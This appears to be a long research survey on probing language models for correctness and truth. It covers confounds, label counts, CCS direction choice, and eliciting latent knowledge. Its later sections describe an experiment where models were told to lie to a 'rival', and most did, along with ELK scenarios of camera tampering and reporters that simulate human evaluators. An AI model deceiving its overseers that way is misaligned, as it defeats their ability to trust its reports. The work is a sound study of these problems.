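A probe can score well by reading information that the model doesn't use. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, tested whether a model uses such information by switching off parts of it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries combinations and comments on each, writing "not 28" after 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and "this works" after 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. A linear probe predicted the comment with more than 90% accuracy in most layers.

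The model has 576 attention heads, components that bring information forward from earlier in the text. When an attempt was right, 33 of them drew heavily on the target number. In 300 test cases, switching off three of these heads made the model reject nearly all correct solutions and keep searching.

This is good evidence that the model checks an attempt by comparing it with the target. But the target is in the prompt, so a person could make the same comparison. The mechanism may be more complex in other models. When the researchers switched off similar heads in a 14-billion-parameter general reasoning model, it usually rejected the correct solution at first and then corrected itself.

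### Separating correctness from difficulty

A probe can get a high AUROC without any information about individual answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two questions and gets nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A probe gives every attempt at the easy question a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. There are 100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one:

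| Pair | Number of pairs | Points for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to the easy question, wrong answer to the hard one | 81 | 81 |
| Both answers to the same question | 18 | 9, because ties count as half |
| Right answer to the hard question, wrong answer to the easy one | 1 | 0 |

The probe's AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

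AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the AUROC within questions is 0.5. With only one attempt per question, λ is zero and the overall AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks questions.

Differences in problem difficulty can explain scores as high as those in published work. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct from the results of other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without reading the solution. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 overall, but 0.496, about chance, when comparing solutions to the same problem.

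That result concerns the start of the reasoning, so it doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, who read activations after the model had reached an answer. They did not make a comparison within questions, but Bulut predicts that their scores would also shrink substantially in one.

Some probes do pass this test. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning about logic puzzles, leaving out any text that already stated an answer. The probe scored the right answer higher than a wrong answer to the same puzzle in 74% of 73 pairs. The signal was strongest when the wrong answer came sooner, so the probe may partly detect how soon the model will answer. A language model trained to judge the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well.

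### Separating correctness from confidence

A probe that separates right from wrong answers to the same question may still be reading the model's confidence, because models are often surer of their right answers. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, compared programs written for the same task. For one code model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and the best measure of the model's confidence had 0.838. For another, the figures were 0.677 and 0.703. The probe had no clear advantage over confidence, even though the researchers chose the best layer using the test scores, which favours the probe.

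A more direct test uses answers about which the model's own judgement is wrong. For *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled eight answers per question from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and kept one right and one wrong answer. Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer and kept the pairs on which it gave confident replies. This produces four groups:

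| | The model accepts its answer | The model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Correctness and judgement agree | A correctness probe should score this higher |
| Wrong answer | A probe that tracks the model's judgement should score this higher | Correctness and judgement agree |

For example, if a model works out 14 × 14 as 197 and accepts it, the answer belongs in the bottom left. Lu fitted a probe by subtracting the average activations of wrong answers from those of right ones, without using the model's judgements. For each of four models, Lu fitted the probe on mathematics and tested it on film facts, and vice versa. When correctness and the model's judgement disagreed, the probe's scores tended to match the judgement: in all eight tests, wrong answers that the model accepted tended to rank above right answers that it rejected.

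Errors in long reasoning show a similar pattern. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a correctness probe on an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions to hard mathematics problems. Some solutions were recoverable until a single step ruined them. The probe rated 81% of these as probably right, compared with 47% of wrong solutions that stayed recoverable throughout. The reason may be that a model appears confident once it has settled on a wrong path. However, a probe trained differently on the same activations ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

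Other results suggest that correctness probes read more than confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares probes with the models' stated confidence on the half of the questions where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong. The probes' AUROC was typically 0.18 or 0.30 higher than stated confidence's, depending on how the researchers fitted the probes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on correctness separated right answers from wrong ones, but probes trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning did not. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction for accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the confidence a model expresses in words.

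These findings are compatible with Lu's, because "confidence" can mean several things. A probe's output may be independent of how sure the model sounds and still track whether the model accepts the answer.

### Controls for a correctness probe

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a useful minimum standard. A probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier that sees the question's text. If a model has never read about 2025, for instance, a classifier can predict many of its errors by looking for that year. The same reasoning leads to a control for each simpler explanation:

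| What the probe may be reading | Control | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The question's difficulty | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | Bulut's rebuilt probe fell from 0.849 to 0.496 |
| The style of the answer | Train a classifier on the answer's text | In the tests by Subhnil and colleagues, text features reached 0.77 and the probe 0.81 |
| The model's confidence | Test on answers that the model wrongly accepts or rejects | Lu's probes followed the model's judgement |
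| An answer already in the text | Stop reading before the model states one | In an earlier test by Kirin, 56% of the texts already stated the correct conclusion |
| Whether the model ran out of room | Raise the length limit and set aside unfinished answers | Kirin counted 60.6% of answers as correct with a short limit, but 94.2% of finished answers with a longer one |

### Using these results to choose a truth feature

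Correctness probes can help find questions whose answers the model encodes. A researcher can sample several answers to each question and keep the questions that get both right and wrong answers. If a probe ranks the right answers higher and beats a text classifier, the activations contain information about the answer. The researcher has to test this at the position where they will read the truth feature. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is missing, since it could be in another layer or in a form a linear probe can't read.

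The results also make "I am confident" a rival candidate, which could refer to either of two features. The first measures how certain the model is, whether it judges a statement true or false. Matched statements easily rule this feature out. If a model can identify a number's factors, it may be as certain that "ends in 7" is false as that "ends in 3" is true, so the feature would score both statements highly and have an AUROC near 0.5.

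The other feature measures whether the model would accept the statement if asked, which is much harder to separate from truth. If the model judges 90% of the labelled statements correctly, the feature will match 90% of the labels. Questions that the model gets wrong through ignorance don't help separate the two, because a truth feature would fail on them too.

The researcher needs questions that the model answers wrongly even though its activations contain the right answer. Misleading prompts can create such cases. When Burns and his co-authors put wrong answers in the prompt, one model's accuracy fell but the accuracy of CCS did not. A researcher could do the same with verifiable questions, after confirming that the model answers them correctly under a normal prompt. A truth feature should then stay accurate, while a feature that tracks what the model will accept should lose accuracy along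 with the model's answers.

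## Choosing among the candidates: how many labels and which statistics

Suppose a search finds eight candidate truth features, one of which tracks the truth. In the ideal case, three labels are enough to identify it. The researcher picks three questions on which the eight candidates give all eight possible patterns of answers, then keeps the candidate whose pattern matches the labels. In general, choosing among k candidates this way takes log₂ k labels.

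Real candidates need more labels because their answers rarely divide so neatly. If the answers of seven rivals are random, the chance that at least one rival matches every label doesn't fall below 1% until there are ten labels. The truth feature also makes mistakes, so the researcher has to compare scores rather than discard a candidate for one wrong answer.

### How many labels the choice takes

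Each candidate gets one point for every label it matches. On each question, the truth feature's score minus the rival's is 1 if only the truth feature is right, −1 if only the rival is right, and 0 otherwise. The long-run average of this difference is the gap, g. If the truth feature is right 90% of the time and the rival is a human simulator that guesses correctly half the time, g is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

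The rival can tie or win only if the average difference in the sample is zero or less, which is at least g below its long-run value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of n independent numbers falls that far short. For numbers between −1 and 1, it gives

P(the rival ties or wins) ≤ exp(−n g²/2)

There are k − 1 rivals, so the chance that any of them ties or wins is at most k − 1 times this. If the researcher will accept a chance d of a wrong choice, solving for n gives

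n ≥ (2/g²) ln((k − 1)/d)

With eight candidates, a gap of 0.4 and a 1% chance of error, this is 12.5 × ln 700, or 82 labels. The table gives the number for other cases, with d still at 1%.

| Gap to the best rival | 8 candidates | 1,024 candidates | About a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 82 | 145 | 231 |
| 0.2 | 328 | 577 | 924 |
| 0.1 | 1,311 | 2,308 | 3,694 |
| 0.05 | 5,241 | 9,229 | 14,775 |

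A long list of candidates is therefore much less of a problem than a small gap. Increasing the number of candidates from eight to a million multiplies the number of labels needed by less than three, but halving the gap multiplies it by four. If the rival simulates an expert who gets 80% of the questions right, the gap is only 0.1. In that case, finding questions that the expert can't answer may take less work than labelling 1,311 questions that the expert usually gets right.

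Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, derive a similar bound for choosing the best of several classifiers. Their bound gives 93 labels, compared with 82 here, because it limits the error in each classifier's score separately instead of the error in the difference between scores.

Both bounds are conservative because they hold for any pattern of mistakes. If the truth feature's mistakes are unrelated to the simulator's guesses, the truth feature alone is right on 45% of questions and the simulator alone on 5%. A tighter calculation for that case gives 30 labels. But a researcher seldom knows the pattern in advance, so 82 is safer to plan for.

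Two candidates may also be almost equally accurate, for example when they are the same feature read at neighbouring layers. No reasonable number of labels will separate them, but the bound still guarantees, with probability at least 1 − d, that the winner's accuracy is less than g below the best candidate's.

### Comparing candidates on the same questions

Once the labels are in, the researcher has to estimate the gap and its uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating both from the differences on individual questions. Suppose a truth feature gets 180 of 200 questions right and a simulated expert gets 160:

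| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truth feature right | 156 | 24 |
| Truth feature wrong | 4 | 16 |

The two candidates' scores differ by ten percentage points. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the 95% margin of error is 6.9 points. Calculating it from the question-by-question differences reduces it to 5.0 points, about as much as doubling the number of questions would. The margin shrinks because the candidates tend to get the same questions wrong, and subtracting cancels out this shared variation.

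Each added comparison raises the chance that at least one will mislead. If the truth feature is compared with seven other candidates, the interval for each gap has to widen to keep the overall error rate at 5%, here from 5–15 points to about 3–17. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a single statistical model to all the scores at once. In its comparison of six language models, claims about their ranking held up only with both pairing and this kind of correction. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

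The bound applies to accuracy but not directly to AUROC, because the true-false comparisons that make up an AUROC aren't independent. A simple alternative is to use matched pairs of statements and give a candidate one point each time it scores the true statement above its false partner. Each pair then counts as one question. This also avoids choosing a cut-off between "true" and "false", which can shift when the prompt changes.

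### Random and one-sided label errors

If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a truth feature with 90% accuracy matches 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A guesser still matches 50%, so the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.32 and the number of labels needed rises from 82 to 128. In general, random errors at rate e shrink a gap of g to (1 − 2e)g. An error rate of 20% raises the number needed to 228, which is inconvenient but manageable.

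More labels don't help if the labelling errors favour a rival feature. If the example with the expert is scaled up to 1,000 questions, the truth feature gets 900 right and the simulated expert gets 800. On 120 of the questions, only the truth feature is right. If the questions are about programs, and on 60 of those 120 the tests wrongly pass a faulty program that also fools the expert, the truth feature loses 60 points and the rival gains 60. The rival then wins by 860 to 840. Only 6% of the labels are false, but a larger sample with the same pattern of errors would make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice.

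In the worst case, errors at rate e reduce a gap of g to g − 2e, so an error rate above half the gap can reverse the result. The SWE-ABS tests found that 19.8% of passing patches were wrong. If half of all labels were "correct" and a fifth of those were false, e would be about 0.1. That could reverse a gap of 0.1, but not one of 0.4.

The best defence is to check the labels on questions where the two candidates disagree, because those labels decide the result. In this example there are only 140 such questions out of 1,000, so an expert could review all 140 or a random sample of them. The expert shouldn't know which candidate each label favours.

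### Which end of the probe means "true"

Someone still has to decide which end of a CCS probe means "true", a step that Farquhar and colleagues call "truth-disambiguation". Published methods often use labels for it. For example, Canavan and colleagues chose the direction of each fully unsupervised probe that gave the higher AUROC. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) likewise trains probes without labels but scores them with labels.

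Choosing the better end of a probe on the test questions inflates its score, because the score can then never fall below 50%. A random probe will average about 54% on 82 questions and 59% on 20. Comparing the probe's score with that of a random probe scored the same way corrects for this. When choosing among candidates, the researcher can count each end of each probe as a separate candidate. Eight probes then become 16 candidates, and the number of labels needed rises from 82 to 92.

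Burns and colleagues sketch a way to tell, without labels, which of a probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "or" should then give a true statement, and joining them with "and" a false one. The group that contains the "or" statement is therefore the true one. This works only if the model and the probe handle "and" and "or" correctly, so the result is worth checking against a few labels.

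Which end of a feature means "true" can also differ between types of question. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) discusses a published probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another. On statements that one number is smaller than another, the probe was right 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. A classifier that saw only the wording got all of these "smaller than" statements wrong, so the smaller model's probe may have learned which numbers tend to come first in true statements.

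A researcher who re-chose the "true" end to suit the new statements would have reported 93% instead of 7%, hiding the failure. The direction and its "true" end should therefore stay fixed for every template. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly recommends scoring one frozen direction across truthful and deceptive contexts and reporting the results beside those of any refitted probes. Its probes gave correct answers at middle layers but reversed ones at later layers, so changing the layer can also flip the answer.

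### Questions from the same template

The bound assumes that the questions are independent, but a generator can produce thousands of near copies. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses 600 logic problems, made by writing each of 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. If a candidate's success depended only on the structure, the 600 problems would count as only 30 independent questions, fewer than the 82 needed to choose among eight candidates.

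Usually the answer lies somewhere in between. If each template produces m questions and the differences in score within a template have correlation ρ, then N questions are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 600 problems are worth 125. That is enough for eight candidates with a gap of 0.4, but not for 1,024.

Miller measured this effect on existing benchmarks. One has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its true margin of error was about three times the naive one, so it was only about as precise as 1,000 independent questions. Another has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and its true margin was 1.9 times the naive one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

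A simple and safe solution is to average the differences within each template and use the number of templates as n. Another is to draw whole templates at random, with replacement, and recalculate the gap thousands of times to see how much it varies. The matched groups of four statements about two numbers need the same treatment, since their labels are linked by design.

What counts as a template depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. A thousand products of fresh random primes provide a thousand independent tests of whether a candidate tracks the last digit of a factor, but only one test of whether it tracks the truth on checkable questions in general.

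### Layers and prompts count as candidates

Using the same labels to choose a layer and a prompt increases the number of candidates. Eight features read at 80 layers with ten prompts make 6,400 combinations. If their answers were all independent coin flips, the best combination would probably get about 58 of 82 questions right, or 71%. Counting every combination as a candidate raises the required number of labels to 168. This overstates the problem somewhat, because neighbouring layers give similar answers, but the winner's score will still be too high, so the researcher needs fresh questions to measure its accuracy.

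These choices are easy to overlook because researchers often make them before the main experiment. Canavan and colleagues read the layer where CCS did best on a set of school mathematics problems. In a test of how little data CCS needs, Burns and colleagues trained it on the prompt that gave the model the highest accuracy. Both choices use labels. In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.

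### Stopping early

Planted puzzles come with their labels, so there is little reason to limit how many are used. When each label takes hours of computing or an expert's time, the researcher can test the candidates one question at a time and stop once one is clearly best. The stopping rule has to account for repeated checks, because a candidate that is worse in the long run may still be ahead at one of them.

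In the example with a guessing simulator, the truth feature is right on 90% of the questions on which the two disagree. Each disagreement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the truth feature by nine if it is right, or divides them by nine if it is wrong. The chance that the simulator ever gets three points ahead is at most 1 in 9³, or 1 in 729. With seven such rivals, the chance that any of them does is at most 7 in 729, just under 1%. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as one candidate leads every other by three points. This takes seven or eight questions on average against a single rival, and somewhat more against seven.

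This large reduction in labels depends on the truth feature winning 90% of the disagreements. If it won only 60%, a three-point lead would pick the wrong one of two candidates 23% of the time. Choosing among eight candidates with a 1% chance of error would then require a 17-point lead. It is best to set the required lead in advance, based on the smallest advantage worth detecting.

The researcher should also put the questions in random order beforehand and wait for each answer in turn. Otherwise a solver working on many questions at once would finish the easy ones first, and the researcher would choose the feature using only those.

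### Labelling the questions on which candidates disagree

The truth feature and the simulated expert got different results on only 28 of the 200 questions in the table, so the other 172 labels didn't help distinguish them. A researcher could have labelled just those 28, because finding where two candidates disagree doesn't require knowing the answers.

Lee and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers. They trained several classifiers that all fit the same data but disagreed on new, unlabelled images. They then labelled the images with the most disagreement and kept the classifier that got the most right. In one task, every waterbird in the training data appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could learn to rely on either the bird or the background. Using four labels to choose between two classifiers worked better than two methods that used 128 labels to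 retrain one. In another task, one label was enough when they chose the image by disagreement, but they needed up to 32 when they chose images at random.

Newer methods also use the pattern of agreement to decide what to label next:

| Method | Tested on | Largest reported saving in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model Selector | More than 1,500 classifiers on 16 datasets | 94% |
| CODA | 26 model-selection tasks | Upwards of 70% |

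Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) introduced Model Selector in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, and Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) introduced CODA in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*. Each paper reports label savings relative to the best earlier method in its own tests, so the two papers' savings aren't comparable. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) covers questions that arrive one at a time. These results come from ordinary classifiers, and the methods may save fewer labels on truth probes.

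Selecting disagreements also concentrates label errors. In the example with 60 false labels among 1,000, all 60 are among the 140 disagreements, so the error rate is 43% there, compared with 6% overall. Ambiguously worded questions will also be more common there. This method is therefore safest for labels with strong certificates, such as factorisations. The candidates' scores on the selected questions are also a poor guide to their general accuracy, which the researcher has to measure on a random sample.

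### A protocol

1. **List the candidates.** Include every layer, prompt and end of a probe that could still win. Merge candidates that give the same answers on almost all unlabelled questions. Add a random probe and a classifier that sees only the text for comparison.
2. **Plan the sample.** Choose g and d, allow for label errors, and calculate n. Count templates instead of questions if questions from the same template may be related.
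3. **Split the questions.** Keep one set for tuning, one for choosing and one for the final measurement, with no template in more than one set.
4. **Record the answers.** Save every candidate's answers before anyone sees the labels, along with the stopping rule.
5. **Choose a candidate.** Compare scores on the second set and check the labels on which the leader and its closest rivals disagree.
6. **Measure the winner once.** Use the third set, without changing the layer, prompt or direction. If the gap could plausibly be zero, report a tie. More labels may break it, unless the candidates agree on every label.

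The report should let a reader redo the comparison. The figures below are for the invented example of 200 questions, assuming one question per template and seven rival candidates.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions and templates | 200 questions, 200 templates |
| Candidates compared, and how many the researcher tried in total | 8 features, 6,400 combinations with layers and prompts |
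| Labels used for tuning and for finding the "true" end | 100, none of them used again |
| Questions that only the winner or only the runner-up got right | 24 and 4 |
| Gap, with an interval that allows for all seven rivals | 10 points (3 to 17) |
| False labels found among the disagreements | 0 of 28 |
| Scores on each type of question, with the direction fixed | One row per type, including any below 50% |

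## Whether verified labels rule out a simulated human who runs the checker

Labels cannot distinguish the truth feature from a rival that matches all the same labels, however many there are. One such rival is a feature that tracks what a person would conclude after running the checker on a valid certificate.

### Five rivals, from weakest to strongest

A human simulator can imagine people with very different resources. A feature could also leave people out and track whether the checker would accept a certificate. The table compares these rivals on three statements, assuming that the model knows the answer to each:

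- "The smaller prime factor of x ends in 7", where x is a new product of two large primes.
- "No three consecutive numbers are all powerful", a conjecture that computers have confirmed up to 10¹⁴.
- "Caffeine improves learning in college students", which no computation can settle.

| What the feature tracks | Factoring statement | Open conjecture | Caffeine statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unaided person's answer | A guess | A guess, or expert opinion | Popular opinion |
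| The answer of a person with a computer | A guess, if x is large enough | Probably "true", because searches have found no counterexample | Whatever the published studies suggest |
| The answer of a person with the checker but no certificate | A guess | The same as with a computer | The same as with a computer |
| The answer of a person who has seen the certificate | Right | Right if a proof or refutation exists, otherwise the same as with a computer | The same as with a computer |
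| Whether the checker would accept a certificate | Right | Right if a proof or refutation exists, otherwise a low score for both the conjecture and its negation | A low score for both the statement and its negation |
| The truth | Right | Right | Right |

The checker is little use without a certificate. A person can feed it one possible factor after another, which is feasible for the 8,363 five-digit primes but not for the roughly 10⁴⁸ primes with 50 digits. Good factoring questions therefore rule out the unaided person, the person with a computer and the person with only the checker, because all three have to guess.

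A person who has seen the factors only has to multiply them, and will give the right answer every time.

### Why more labels don't break the tie

The label on a statement records which answer has a certificate that the checker accepts. A simulated human who sees that certificate and runs the checker will match the label, and so will a truth feature if the label is correct. The two can differ only on questions with a false label or no label. False labels favour the simulated human. If a bug in the checker makes 2% of the labels wrong, a perfect truth feature matches 98% of them, while the simulated human matches them all.

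A less capable model doesn't help distinguish the two features either. If it can factor only 80% of the numbers, both features are right on those and no better than chance on the rest.

Fermat's test for prime numbers shows the problem on a small scale. To test n, it picks a number a and checks whether a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Every prime n passes unless a is a multiple of n. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes for every a that shares no factor with it. Such numbers are called Carmichael numbers, and there are only 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. If a researcher labelled every number that passed as "prime", a feature for "passes Fermat's test" would match every label, while a feature for "is prime" would disagree with the labels on some Carmichael numbers. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses primality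 tests as its leading example when it asks whether two different causes of the same result can be impossible to tell apart efficiently.

A stronger check separates the two features here, because dividing 561 by 3 shows that it isn't prime. The same approach works for programs, where extra tests can expose faults that a weak test suite misses. The researcher has to look for such cases deliberately, since a random sample of numbers will rarely include a Carmichael number. Even then, the stronger check can't rule out a feature that tracks what that check would accept.

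### Better labels and better simulators

Christiano and colleagues faced the same problem with the imaginary vault. In one of their proposals, which resembles planting, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who watches the video, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering. The operator's label is still correct, so it counts against a feature that simulates the observer.

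But it doesn't count against a feature that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. That simulator is wrong only when the AI system itself fails to notice the tampering, and then a truthful reporter would be wrong too. The two differ later, when the system finds an attack that depends on physics nobody understands, because only the truthful reporter mentions it.

If AI assistants also teach people the missing physics, the remaining rival is a simulator of the best-informed person those assistants could produce. Christiano and colleagues argue that this person could still know less than the AI system, because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it. Their example is protein folding, where a model that explains why a protein folds in a particular way might take far more computation to train than one that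 predicts the shape.

The Alignment Research Center, where the report was written, later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Some of these involved a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on, whose judgements eventually become correct. They aimed to produce a model that reports the truth by training it on labels from the first N evaluators. The center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) points out that training could instead produce a simulator of some later evaluator, H(M). This evaluator would be better than any that supplied labels, but some kinds of tampering could still fool it. Telling the model which evaluator produced each label prevents it from using one H(M) for everything, but it may then behave badly when asked to imitate an evaluator beyond the ones it was trained on.

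### Removing one rival without labels

A researcher can test for the feature that tracks only whether the checker would accept a certificate. No certificate exists for either answer to the caffeine question, so this feature would give both a score near 0. The loss that contrast-consistent search uses would then be

[0 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 1

which is worse than the 0.25 for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. A truth feature should give the two answers opposite scores and have a loss near 0 if the model is confident.

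The simulated person passes this test, because people have opinions about caffeine and usually won't accept both a statement and its negation. Burns's idea of looking for uncertainty doesn't help much either, because a person who has seen the factors of x is completely sure. The person can be just as sure about an uncheckable question and still be wrong. For example, someone who has verified the digital signature on the vault's video may be certain the diamond is safe, even if a thief has put a picture of it in front of the camera.

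### An experiment in which two labels always agreed

*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a controlled version of this problem. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model is supposed to tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either one.

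On rival trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The table shows the results at the final layer of models from several families.

| How the model treated rivals | Setups | AUROC for truth, trained on ally trials | AUROC for truth, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied on about 80% of trials or more | 8 | 0.000–0.165 | 1.000 |
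| Gave the same value whatever the bit was | 2 | 0.815 and 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first eight setups, the ally-trained probes followed the prescribed answer and ranked nearly every rival trial the wrong way. In the other two, they mostly followed the truth. The ally labels were equally uninformative in all ten, so no one could have used them to predict whether the probes would follow the prescribed answer or the truth.

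In another test, one model received several versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Two probes were each trained on ally trials under a different version. Under one of those versions, both probes got every new ally question right, but on the rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. Perfect agreement on the labelled questions is therefore weak evidence that two probes will agree elsewhere.

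The probes trained on both kinds of trial show that the true bit was still readable. They don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because they also had about twice as many training examples. And since the prompt states the bit, the probes may only have read a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000 in deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B, but two tests on Llama-3.1-8B gave 0.87 and 0.96.

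The biggest limitation of this remedy for choosing a truth feature is that it needs labelled questions on which the truth and the rival feature give different answers. If the rival feature tracks what a person who has seen the certificate would believe, ruling it out requires questions on which a valid certificate misleads that person and the researcher knows the right answer from another source, but a correct checker never produces such questions.

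A researcher could partly rule out a simulated human by putting a faulty check in the prompt. For example, the prompt could say that Alice's broken calculator confirmed a false pair of factors for x. A feature that tracks Alice's conclusion would then mark the factors as correct, while one that tracks the truth should still mark them as incorrect. This can detect a simulation of a person the prompt describes, but not a simulation of an ideal person whose calculator works.

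Even labelled conflicts don't always produce a good probe. To remove the effect of the model's judgement, Lu also fitted a probe by comparing right and wrong answers separately among those the model accepted and those it rejected. The probe still tended to follow that judgement when it was fitted on mathematics and tested on film facts, or the other way round.

### Would a model contain such a rival?

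There is a good argument that a model wouldn't simulate a person running a checker. The prompt contains only x, so the model has to find the factors itself. It can then read off the last digit of the smaller one. To simulate the person, it would also have to represent someone receiving the factors, multiplying them and drawing a conclusion. These extra steps don't change the answer, so training does little to reinforce them.

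However, a feature that takes much less computation would give the same answers as the simulated person. It could track the truth wherever the model has found a certificate and popular opinion everywhere else. The Alignment Research Center describes similar mixtures when it considers training a series of reporters for increasingly capable models. If a new model represents some facts in a new way, its reporter might keep translating the old representation truthfully but use a human simulator for the new one. A linear probe could easily form such a mixture if the model stored the truth of formal statements in one direction and popular opinion about everyday claims in another, because the probe could add the two.

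There may be many other rivals. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* argues that a model good at role-play could represent hundreds of viewpoints, not the few that Burns expected. The post's examples include a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman banal liberal. Both would factor x correctly but disagree about economics, so factoring labels couldn't rule out either. The post allows that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the other viewpoints, but says this needs an experiment.

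### Simplicity and cost as tie-breakers

If two features fit the labels equally well, the researcher could prefer the one that is simpler or takes less computation. Christiano and colleagues examined several rules of this kind for training a reporter, and the prize entrants proposed others, but each rule has a counterexample.

| Rule | Why it might favour the truth | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
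| Prefer the simpler reporter | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a truthful reporter only has to look up facts | If the AI system represents a room as atoms, finding the people in it may take a more complicated rule than imitating a person |
| Prefer less computation | A truthful reporter can reuse what the system has already worked out | The cost of imitating a person may stay fixed while the cost of translation grows with the system |
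| Prefer information available earlier | The system may work out that the diamond is gone before it works out what the camera will show | If a robber tampers with the camera first, the system can tell what people will believe before it knows whether the theft will happen |
| Reject a reporter whose internal workings help predict human behaviour | A simulator contains a model of people | A scrambled simulator could give the same answers without being useful for anything else |

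Not all of these carry over to choosing among probes. Linear probes at the same layer have the same number of weights and need the same arithmetic, so the relevant differences in simplicity and compute are in the model's own computation, where they are much harder to measure. The scrambled simulator is a smaller concern, because choosing a feature in a finished model doesn't train the model to hide anything.

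The easiest rule to apply is to prefer earlier layers, but the ally-and-rival game gives mixed evidence for it. When the prompt stated the bit, choosing an earlier layer would have fixed several ally-trained probes, which failed at the final layer but had an AUROC of 1.000 at earlier ones. It would not have helped when Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit, because the ally-trained probe's AUROC never exceeded 0.551 at any layer tested.

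Christiano and colleagues had more hope for rules based on computation time. They couldn't rule out a dataset on which reporting the truth takes so much less computation than simulating a person that training would favour it. Questions that are hard to answer but easy to check seem a natural source for such a dataset, because a simulator can't get them right without solving a hard problem, but a problem as hard as breaking good encryption may be too hard for the truthful reporter as well. Even a suitable dataset wouldn't rule out the mixed feature, which does no extra computation on the labelled questions.

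The strongest simulated person may also be too slow or complicated to compute, or may be right about everything. The Alignment Research Center accepts this as possible but says showing it would take a new argument.

These counterexamples show that matching the labels can't guarantee that a feature tracks the truth, but they don't show that any existing model contains one of these rivals. The Center was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if it found one plausible failure, however unlikely that failure was in practice. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

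In its later work, the Center looks for explanations of how a model produces its answers, which could in principle distinguish two features that always agree on the labelled questions. *ARC's research agenda* reports that David Matolcsi, who worked there until early 2025, gives the full plan close to no chance of success. He says the Center's researchers usually give the ambitious version a 10–20% chance.

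## Transfer of truth probes between formal and factual statements

A probe that matches the labels on formal statements may not track the truth on other questions, but researchers can test it on factual statements whose answers they already know. Some probes trained only on arithmetic almost always rank simple true statements above false ones. Others, trained to detect whether a model solved a mathematics problem, transfer badly to trivia. Much of this difference probably comes from what the probes had to judge and how hard the questions were.

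### From number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary

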